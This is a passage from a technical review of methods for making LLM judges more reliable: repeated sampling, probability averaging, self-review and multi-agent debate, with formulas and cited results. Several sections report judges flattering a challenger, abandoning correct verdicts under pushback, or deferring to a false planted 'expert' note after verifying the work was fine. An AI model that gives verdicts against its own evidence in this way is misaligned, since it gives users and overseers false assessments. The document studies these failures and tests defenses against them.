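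Correcting the judges with a small number of human scores helped much more. When each judge's scores were averaged over three runs, the typical error was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from ten human-scored essays, lowered the error to 167, and using 100 essays lowered it to 160. Removing the remaining variance between runs would have taken less than 2 points off the original 191. The human scores for the Brazilian essays are themselves imperfect, because they came from practice websites that don't identify their raters. Two trained raters scored each of four sets of English essays, and the best judge's error was smaller than the difference between the two raters on only one set.

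### Why repeats cannot predict accuracy

Classical test theory, the statistics behind school exams, has a formula for how much repetition improves reliability. If single measurements correlate at $r$, averages of $k$ measurements correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If two runs of a judge correlate at 0.7, two averages of five runs each should correlate at 0.92. This correlation measures how well the averages agree with each other, not with the right scores.

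Even as a measure of consistency, such a coefficient depends heavily on how much the judged answers vary in quality. Zhu computed an internal-consistency coefficient that treats the items of a checklist as repeated measurements. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, this coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 when only the variation in answer quality increased. The same judge would therefore look unreliable on a set of answers of similar quality.

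Zhu attributes this to using one judge with one prompt, which produces no variation that comes from the judge alone, so these statistics can't separate the judge's effect from that of the answers. Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones was more informative, and showed that 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. This suggests a problem with those lines, and rewriting them would probably help more than running the judge again.

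### How many samples are worth paying for

The number of votes needed for a stable verdict depends on how consistently the judge gives the same verdict. If it gives one verdict 70% of the time, the majority of about 15 votes will match that verdict 95% of the time. If it gives the verdict only 55% of the time, reaching the same 95% takes about 270 votes.

Yagubyan's experiment shows the same pattern in real judges. Yagubyan drew smaller samples from each set of 50 runs and checked how often their majority verdict matched that of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 runs, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable half of the items, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure only stability, because the samples were compared with the judge's own majority. They also apply to one prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt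 without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of those votes may have been so close that another set of runs would also have changed the verdict.

Tests against human labels suggest taking fewer votes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, check whether research reports and records of coding sessions met specific criteria. Voting raised accuracy in both domains, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. The gain was larger for coding, where the records averaged 49,400 tokens and single verdicts were less accurate.

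The errors that Peng and colleagues found by hand may explain why the gains stop. Some judges counted partial evidence as full compliance, and others demanded things the criterion didn't require. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory. A judge that misreads a criterion in one of these ways will probably do so in most of its samples.

*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for a judge that decided whether two transcripts meant the same thing. Each vote already combined the judgments from both orders of the transcripts. Taking the majority of three votes raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.8543 to 0.8628, and using five or seven votes did no better overall. The gain from three votes is small given that it takes three times as many judge calls.

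Extra verdicts can also fail to help when the aim is to rank systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts a judge needed before it favored the same system as human voters, for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the voters on 22 of the pairs with 25 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match them on 8 pairs at any number tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the judge either preferred the other system or split its verdicts too evenly. The judge may not always be wrong, because human voters have biases too, but more verdicts from the same judge won't resolve the disagreement.

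More elaborate ways of counting votes have brought small gains. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, took 128 samples per question from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a multiple-choice test. They divided the samples into 16 groups and let groups with divided answers pass some of their weight to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy rose from 40.7% with a plain majority to 42.2%. No group had chosen the right answer on most of the questions this method missed, so even perfect selection among the groups' answers would have reached only 44.7%. Reweighting votes also can't help a judge when none of its samples gives the right verdict, though the figures may differ for judges because this test used a small model to answer questions.

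### Averaging probabilities instead of votes

Averaging sampled scores is a way to estimate the mean of the judge's score distribution. If the interface reveals token probabilities, a developer can compute that mean from a single call:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s \, P(s)$$

Suppose a judge scores one answer 7 with probability 0.55 and 8 with probability 0.45, and scores another 7 with probability 0.55 and 6 with probability 0.45. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the mean scores are 7.45 and 6.55, which show a preference for the first answer.

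Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean with using the most likely verdict, for four judges on two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers without reasoning first, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with known winners, from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

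Nearly all of that improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the benchmark counts a tie as half right. The mean picked the winner on 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. By the same calculation, breaking ties adds 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. The gain would presumably be smaller on a test where some answers are equally good.

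Asking for reasoning first weakens the method, because the probabilities then reflect only that one piece of reasoning, while voting can sample several. This narrows the score distribution. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, skipping the reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. GPT-4o was the strongest model they tested, so this may not hold for current reasoning models. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the distribution usually beats taking a single score, though the best way to combine several judges' distributions depended on the task and the judges.

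Probabilities can also make a judge's verdicts more consistent. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) computed mean scores on a finer scale and, for comparisons, added up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders of the answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs where the scores contradicted the direct comparison fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Contradictions within sets of comparisons, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Part of this second improvement comes from declaring fewer ties, because most of the contradictions between comparisons had involved ties, which probabilities rarely produce. Accuracy also rose by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on model size.

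## Asking the judge to review its own verdict

In self-revision, the judge looks for mistakes in its first verdict, so it might correct an error that voting would keep because most of the votes would share it. Two 2023 papers on writing, coding and answering questions made the method popular, but neither tested it on judging.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for three jobs. It writes an output $y_0$ for a task $x$, then writes feedback on that output, then writes a new version with all the earlier outputs and feedback in view:

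$$fb_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, fb_0, \ldots, y_t, fb_t)$$

The model $M$ gets a different instruction for each job. The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal that no more changes are needed. For a judge, $y_0$ would be the verdict with its reasons, and $fb_0$ would be the judge's critique of both.

Self-Refine worked well on open-ended tasks. In pairwise comparisons of GPT-4's dialogue replies, the refined version won 74.6% of the time. On school maths, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because models rarely spotted their own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback said everything looked good on 94% of the maths problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 percentage points. Judging is probably closer to maths, because a "pass" verdict is either right or wrong, while a reply can always be made a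 little more engaging.

Reflexion, introduced by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, adds a score and a memory:

1. An actor model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a reflection model reads the attempt and its score, and writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The note goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three notes, and the actor reads them before trying again.

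Most of the information about success or failure came from outside the model. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the actor retried only the questions it had got wrong, so accuracy could only go up. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the environment responded to each action, and a simple rule triggered a reflection when the actor repeated itself or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the actor completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, but running them still showed how the code behaved.

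On HotPotQA, the written notes raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing the actor its latest attempt did, and retrying without the notes solved none of the failed questions. But the actor still needed to know which answers had failed. Although a judge of code can run tests to find this out, a judge comparing two essays usually has nothing similar to check its verdict against.

### Reviewing without outside feedback

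Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without that information. They had each model answer a question, criticize its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, as in Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

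| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, no feedback | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Access to the correct answers helped mainly by keeping the model from abandoning an answer that was already right. This guidance would reveal even more to a judge choosing between two verdicts, because learning that the first is wrong tells it that the other is right.

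GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. With Llama 2, one round of review lowered maths accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5% under one wording of the review request, but only to 58.0% under another.

Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from a weak first prompt. One task was to write a text that included every concept on a long list. With clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-revision lowered this to 75.1%. A developer whose judge improves on review should therefore check whether the review prompt explains the criteria better than the original prompt did.

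These results come from 2023 models answering questions. They don't show that current reasoning models have the same difficulty, but they are a reason to measure how often a review changes a correct verdict to a wrong one and how often it corrects a wrong verdict.

### When a review raises accuracy

A simple model uses just these two rates. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy before the review. The vulnerability rate $v$ is the chance that a right verdict becomes wrong, and the recovery rate $r$ is the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Accuracy after the review is

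$$a' = a(1-v) + (1-a)r$$

The first term counts right verdicts that survive and the second counts wrong verdicts that the judge repairs. Setting $a' = a$ gives the accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel:

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+v}$$

Suppose $v$ is 0.10 and $r$ is 0.15, so a wrong verdict is more likely to change than a right one. A judge that starts at 70% accuracy still falls to 67.5% after one review, because it has many more right verdicts than wrong ones. Its accuracy approaches 60% with further reviews. With the same rates, a judge that starts at 50% improves to 52.5% after one review.

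Repeated review doesn't make the verdicts stable either. At 60% accuracy, each round reverses 10% of the correct verdicts and 15% of the wrong ones, which is 6% of all verdicts in each case (0.60 × 0.10 and 0.40 × 0.15). Accuracy therefore stays at 60%, but 12% of verdicts change every round.

A review raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{r}{v} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For review to improve its accuracy, a judge that is right 80% of the time needs a recovery rate more than 4 times its vulnerability rate, and at 90% the ratio must exceed 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 96.4% accurate on JudgeBench, would need a ratio of about 27. Better judges may also be better at reviewing, but they have fewer wrong verdicts to correct and more right ones that a review could overturn.

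In the model, every verdict has the same chance of changing in every round. Real judges are more likely to change verdicts on close calls, so the early reviews may cause most of the changes.

### Asking the judge whether it is sure

The effect of a review depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers at temperature 0, then continued the conversation in different ways. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts, so agreement with human preferences stayed at 67%.

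Dutta and Moharir then challenged the judges' verdicts by arguing for the rejected answer. They expressed doubt, gave reasons or claimed that outside experts disagreed. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the challenge mentioned experts. Among verdicts that people had also labeled, the judges abandoned 45% of the right ones and corrected 54% of the wrong ones.

These are the values of $v$ and $r$ in the two-state model. They imply that an initially right verdict was right after the challenge 55% of the time, and an initially wrong one 54% of the time, so the final verdict's accuracy barely depended on whether the first verdict was right. With 68% of first verdicts right, the formula gives an accuracy of about 55% after the challenge.

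This test was deliberately harsh because the challenge always opposed the judge. When Dutta and Moharir chose the answer the challenge would favor without regard to the judge's first verdict, only 19.4% of verdicts changed. Agreement with people fell by 3.3 points when the challenge cited experts, but didn't fall when it expressed doubt or gave reasons. In a series of challenges, some verdicts changed back. The share that differed from the original was 10.2% after an expression of doubt, rose to 39.0% after an appeal to experts, and fell to 18.6% after an argument based on evidence.

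Newer judges also change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as detecting unsafe or toxic text. A single expression of mild doubt reversed 14.0% of yes-or-no verdicts. When the judges scored from 1 to 5 instead, it moved only 0.5% of scores by two points or more, so a graded scale may make a judge less likely to reverse itself completely.

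Across the scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label. For example, if 14% of verdicts change and 60% of those changes are for the worse, accuracy falls by about 3 points. The researchers had selected borderline items, so these rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. On an unselected sample from one safety benchmark, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

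Repeating the same doubt for ten turns raised the share of reversed yes-or-no verdicts to 26.7%. The two-state model, which gives every verdict the same 14% chance of reversing on each turn, predicts that about 48% would differ from the original after ten. The lower observed share suggests that some verdicts are easy to change and others are hard to change.

Reasoning may help a judge keep its verdict when challenged. The three judges with reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts, averaged over all types of challenge, while the other six kept 42% to 70%. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Grok 4.1, which kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without it. Other differences between the companies' models could explain part of the gap between the two groups. Keeping a verdict is also an advantage only when the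 verdict is right.

### When the judge can check but defers anyway

A judge with tools can gather its own external feedback, which should make its reviews more reliable. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They ran each judge three times and took the majority verdict. Then they repeated the process, falsely telling the judge in the prompt that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

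The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, and all four judges reversed some on each of the five datasets. Taking the majority of three runs didn't prevent this, because all three runs included the same note. In one database task, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly but still failed the agent.

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges being tested. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database example. The smaller judges more often invented supporting evidence or stopped investigating too soon. Harmful changes were somewhat more common when the Claude judges took more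 steps to investigate, but this is only a correlation. Difficult tasks may require more steps and also be easier to get wrong.

The wording of the note matters for anyone writing a review prompt. In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge that the agent had made a certain kind of error influenced it much more than asking it to check for that error. The claim had less effect when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge than to a domain expert, but the effect was still substantial. A judge's own first verdict could plausibly influence its review in the same way, although Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

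They also tried four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6 from the note, one of which was a second review that overturned any "fail" verdict for which the judge hadn't cited a specific failure. The table gives the share of right verdicts that the note made wrong and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected. The last column uses the two-state formula to estimate the change in accuracy for a judge that starts at 80%.

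| Protection | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected | Change in accuracy from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −8.4 points |
| Second review | 16% | 29% | −7.0 points |
| Requirement to cite evidence | 16% | 19% | −9.0 points |
| Guidance learned from earlier runs | 8% | 13% | −3.8 points |
| One-line warning about earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | −1.6 points |

The second review helped only slightly. A one-line instruction not to rely on earlier verdicts worked much better, even though it also prevented many useful corrections. The instruction may work less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of misleading note the judge would see.

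### Earlier reviews can change how strict a judge is

Even a review of a different item can affect the next verdict if both take place in the same conversation. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check step-by-step maths solutions. Before some of the checks, they showed the model a conversation in which it had checked and then repaired a solution to another problem. For comparison, they used an equally long conversation about something else.

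On 465 solutions that people had verified as correct, the earlier checking and repair reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. The reductions ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. To see whether the models had become more accurate or just more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested them on faulty solutions and used two measures from signal detection theory:

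$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the share of faulty solutions the judge flags, $F$ is the share of correct solutions it flags, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones, and a higher $c$ means it requires more evidence before flagging a solution.

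Without any earlier conversation, Ministral 3 14B flagged 96.9% of the faulty solutions and 69.1% of the correct ones. After the earlier check and repair, it flagged 95.7% and 62.6%. $d'$ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while $c$ rose from −1.18 to −1.02, so the model had mainly become more lenient. Across all 15 combinations, Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no statistically reliable improvement in $d'$, though they could have missed a small one.

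Leniency helped here because the models were raising too many false alarms. When one of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand, 41 were simply wrong. The same shift would harm a judge that already misses too many errors. The direction of the shift may also depend on the model, since false alarms rose by 1.6 points for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers had excluded that model from the main study because it barely responded to instructions to be stricter or more lenient.

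Turning on reasoning reduced false alarms much more than the earlier conversation did. The rate fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one Qwen model and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other, but reasoning used about 18 times as many output tokens. The earlier check and repair lowered false alarms by a further 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, again by making the models more lenient. Starting a new conversation for each item would avoid this influence.

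### Checking one rule at a time

A developer can also ask for a more careful check within a single call by having the judge go through every rule before it gives a verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Six judges read 500 conversations and decided whether the AI had broken any rule. In separate calls, each judge also checked the same conversations against one rule at a time.

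Liao and colleagues coded "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. They called a judge inconsistent on a conversation $s$ if its verdict on the full set of rules $C$ differed from its highest verdict on any single rule:

$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

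Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some increase is expected, because one stray "yes" among the separate checks makes a judge inconsistent. If each of 57 independent checks had a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one would occur 44% of the time. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the judges also gave significantly different verdicts on most individual rules when they saw the full set, and nearly all of these differences were towards leniency.

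Requiring judges to write a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict made three of them more consistent, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and two less consistent, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The judges nearly always combined their written verdicts correctly, so the inconsistency came from how they read each rule when the others were present.

Two other changes worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdict match its separate checks, which lowered inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations. They also rewrote the rules automatically, adding explicit priorities and exemptions. With the two best rewrites, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all test conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent on only 4.0%.

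None of this shows which verdicts were right, because the rules have no official answer key. The training taught Gemma to agree with its own separate checks, including any mistaken ones. Clearer rules are more promising here because they can determine the right verdict and make the judge more consistent.

### Answering the question before judging

Reviewing works better when it gives the judge something new to compare the answer with. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had the judge answer the question in a separate call, then use that answer as a reference when deciding whether another model's answer was correct. They tested 11 models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 21 tasks.

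Without a reference, all the judges were too generous. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they marked answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than they should have. Judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly gave better judgments when they used their own answers as references than with ordinary step-by-step judging. Lin and colleagues don't expect this 50% threshold to apply to other tests.

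A simplified version of the method shows why the judge's own ability matters. Suppose the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let $g$ be the chance that the judge's answer is right, $p$ the chance that the other model's answer is right, and $m$ the chance that two wrong answers are the same. If the two models make mistakes independently, the chance of a correct verdict is

$$g + (1-g)(1-p)(1-m)$$

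A judge whose own answer is right always gives the right verdict. If its answer is wrong, it rejects every right answer, and its verdict is right only when it rejects a different wrong answer. Suppose 60% of the answers being judged are right ($p = 0.6$) and two wrong answers match 25% of the time ($m = 0.25$). A judge that answers 80% of questions correctly then gives the right verdict 86% of the time, and one that answers 40% correctly does so 58% of the time. Models often make the same mistakes, which would raise $m$ and lower both figures.

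Lin and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether answering first makes repeated verdicts more stable. If the judge writes a new reference answer for each run, differences between the references could change the verdict. Reusing one reference would remove that source of variation, but any mistake in it would affect every run. The method also needs a question with a recognizable right answer. Lin and colleagues tested it only on judging single answers and left pairwise comparisons for later work.

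## How judges debate, and the gains first reported

A judge that reviews its own verdict has only its own reasoning to work from, but in a debate it also reads other judges' reasons, which may contain a point it missed. Much of the early evidence for debate comes from question answering. When researchers tested debate on judging tasks, they found losses as well as gains.

### One debate, step by step

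Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, used a procedure that shows the basic pattern. Seven copies of one model judge the same item:

1. Each copy reads the item alone, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.
2. Each copy receives the item again, along with the panel's earlier verdicts and reasons. The prompt tells it to consider these but make its own assessment.
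3. Each copy writes new reasoning and a new verdict.
4. If all seven agree, the debate ends. Otherwise steps 2 and 3 repeat, for up to ten rounds, and then the majority verdict wins.

Because the first verdicts are independent, researchers can take a vote on them and see what the discussion added.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three judges compare two answers about coping with stress. Alice prefers the more detailed answer. Bob agrees but points out that the other answer is more concise, and Carol rates them equal. After more discussion, the panel declares a tie, which matches the human verdict. A vote after the first round would probably have gone to the more detailed answer.

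### Who speaks when, and who decides

Chan and colleagues tried three ways of organizing the discussion. In the first, the judges spoke in turn, each seeing what the others had already said. In the second, they all answered at once. In the third, they answered at once and another model summarized each round for them. With ChatGPT as the judge, speaking in turn matched human verdicts on 60% of 80 comparisons and the other two versions each matched on 55%, a difference of four comparisons. A drawback of speaking in turn is that only the first judge gives an independent verdict, which may influence all the later ones.

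Other designs give the judges different jobs. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a survey of such systems, describes two that include a critic. In DEBATE, a scorer proposes a score, a critic looks for faults in it, and a commander coordinates the exchange. In CourtEval, a grader proposes a score, a critic attacks it, a defender argues for the text under evaluation, and the grader then revises the score. A critic with these instructions objects whether or not the first score was right. Dutta and Moharir's scripted challenges also came whether or not the verdict was right, and their judges abandoned many correct verdicts.

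The panel also needs a rule for turning its final opinions into one verdict. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven such rules while keeping everything else the same. Under the three consensus rules, discussion continued until more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent chose one answer, ranked the answers, approved as many as it liked or divided 25 points among them.

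These panels of three Llama 3 agents answered questions and did not judge. With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus was on average 2.8 percentage points more accurate than voting across three tests of knowledge. Voting did much better on two of three reasoning tests. The third, StrategyQA, most resembles a judge's task because its questions are yes-or-no. Voting and consensus were almost equally accurate on it, averaging 58.6% and 58.4%.

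Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but much of this gap exists because the design didn't allow voting before the third round. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer. On StrategyQA, adding agents slightly raised accuracy, while longer discussion before the vote slightly lowered it.

### Judges who confer and advocates who argue

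"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge directly.

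In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with language models. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only their arguments, including quotations that a program had checked against the text. LLM judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with debate and 48% without any help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

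These gains come largely from giving the judge information it lacked. An LLM judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Every judge on a panel already sees the full item, so Khan and colleagues' result doesn't show that conferring would help them.

An adversarial format can even reduce accuracy when the judge already has all the information it needs. Hu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to test a format in which debaters argued for and against a position before a judge. It was less accurate than a single-pass verdict on four of five datasets, including LLMBar, where accuracy was 73.92% with the debate and 76.68% without it. They suspect that giving the wrong side an equal hearing gives it an equal chance to persuade the judge.

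### The first results

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularised debate among equals. Three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. On 100 school maths problems, a single copy solved 77, a vote among copies solved 81, and debate solved 85. The standard errors are about 4 points, so debate's lead over voting could be due to chance. The lead was larger on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, where debate got 81.8% correct and voting got 69.0%.

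In some cases every debater started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote cannot do. For example, ChatGPT and Google's Bard tried to work out how long an interrupted download would take. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT found the correct answer, 160. Because the two first answers differed, at least one had to be wrong. When judges choose between only two verdicts and all of them are wrong, they all agree, so they get no such warning.

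Du and colleagues also found that the copies of the model were "agreeable" and almost always converged on one answer, sometimes a wrong one that they then confidently affirmed. Prompts that made the copies keep their own answers for longer slowed agreement and improved the final answers.

ChatEval brought debate to judging. Chan and colleagues compared panels with single judges on 80 pairs of answers that three people had also compared. These are the same 80 pairs on which Wang, Li and colleagues had tested voting with both answer orders, so all three methods can go side by side:

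| Judge | Single judge | Vote of six samples | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.8% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

With ChatGPT, debate matched the human majority on five more pairs than a single judge did, and with GPT-4, on two more. It beat the vote by one pair with each model. With so few comparisons, these results can't show that debate is better than voting, or even that it clearly helps GPT-4.

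The ChatGPT gain also depended on giving each judge a different role. When all the judges had the same role description, accuracy was 53.8%, equal to that of a single judge. Chan and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so judges with identical instructions probably had little to disagree about. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

On a second task, rating dialogue replies, debate raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.658 to 0.684, a relative gain of about 4%. However, its correlation on whether replies were grounded in the given facts fell from 0.774 to 0.722. Yu's survey reports that ChatEval gained roughly 10–16% over a single judge, but those percentages come from a comparison with G-Eval, a different scoring method.

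### Seven judges on six datasets

Hu and colleagues ran a much larger test and compared debate directly with a majority vote. Each panel had seven copies of one model, sampled at temperature 1.0. The six datasets were:

- BIG-Bench, from which they took statements about sports that the judge marks as plausible or not
- JudgeBench, in a version with 620 pairs of answers
- LLMBar, the set of tricky comparisons
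- TruthfulQA, where the judge picks the true answer from three
- MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything, which compare answers about images

The table gives the accuracy of the vote, then that of a debate of up to ten rounds. For the image tasks, the Qwen judge was a version that can read images.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 70.80 → 71.10 | 76.60 → 72.20 | 81.80 → 74.00 | 81.50 → 82.30 |
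| JudgeBench | 54.60 → 56.70 | 59.52 → 59.68 | 60.84 → 58.90 | 66.13 → 68.06 |
| LLMBar | 57.83 → 58.83 | 66.22 → 69.81 | 60.25 → 62.58 | 77.75 → 81.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.15 → 41.62 | 62.39 → 58.51 | 53.94 → 55.34 | 72.01 → 74.30 |
| MLLM-Judge | 61.62 → 62.75 | 60.88 → 60.38 | – | 68.00 → 69.25 |
| JudgeAnything | 84.96 → 84.96 | 68.42 → 67.67 | – | 83.46 → 85.71 |

Debate was more accurate in 15 of the 22 cases, less accurate in 6 and equal in 1. The losses were larger than most of the gains, so the average improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. Gemini gained on all six datasets, by 2.1 points on average, and Gemma gained 1.0. Qwen lost 1.0 points and Llama lost 1.5.

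Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Hu and colleagues give a ± value for each accuracy and call it a standard error, but the values match 95% margins of error, which are about twice as large. For example, an accuracy of 58.90% on JudgeBench's 620 pairs has a standard error of 1.98 points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives the 3.87 they report.

If the vote and the debate were independent samples with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin for the difference between them would be

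$$\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

Only three of the 22 differences exceed their margins, and two of those are losses. Gemini gained 4.08 points on LLMBar, where its margin is 3.2. On BIG-Bench, Llama lost 7.80 points, more than twice its margin of 3.6, and Qwen lost 4.40 points, which also exceeds its margin. If the ± values really were standard errors, Gemini's gain would be only 1.3 standard errors, and Llama's loss 2.2.

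Gemini's gain is also less certain than its margin suggests. The LLMBar figures are consistent with about 1,200 judgments, but the dataset has only 419 comparisons, so the researchers presumably had each one judged several times. Repeated judgments of the same item add less information than judgments of new items. However, the vote and the debate used the same items, so an item-by-item test might have detected smaller differences.

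Hu and colleagues say the results on BIG-Bench are weak because the task is simple, so judges mostly agree from the start and have little to gain from debate. This could explain a gain near zero, but not why the accuracy of Llama's panel fell below even its single-pass accuracy of 78.67%. For that to happen, the discussion must have led many judges to abandon correct verdicts.

The researchers also tried passing on only the five most varied responses after each round, to keep different views in the discussion. This raised accuracy in 10 of the 22 cases and lowered it in 12.

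The comparison favored debate in one respect, because the vote used seven calls per item while a full debate could use 77. Later debate prompts were also longer because they included earlier judgments. On LLMBar, seven judgments of typical length add about 900 tokens to a query of about 320. A fairer test would give the vote a similar amount of compute.

### When one judge is much stronger

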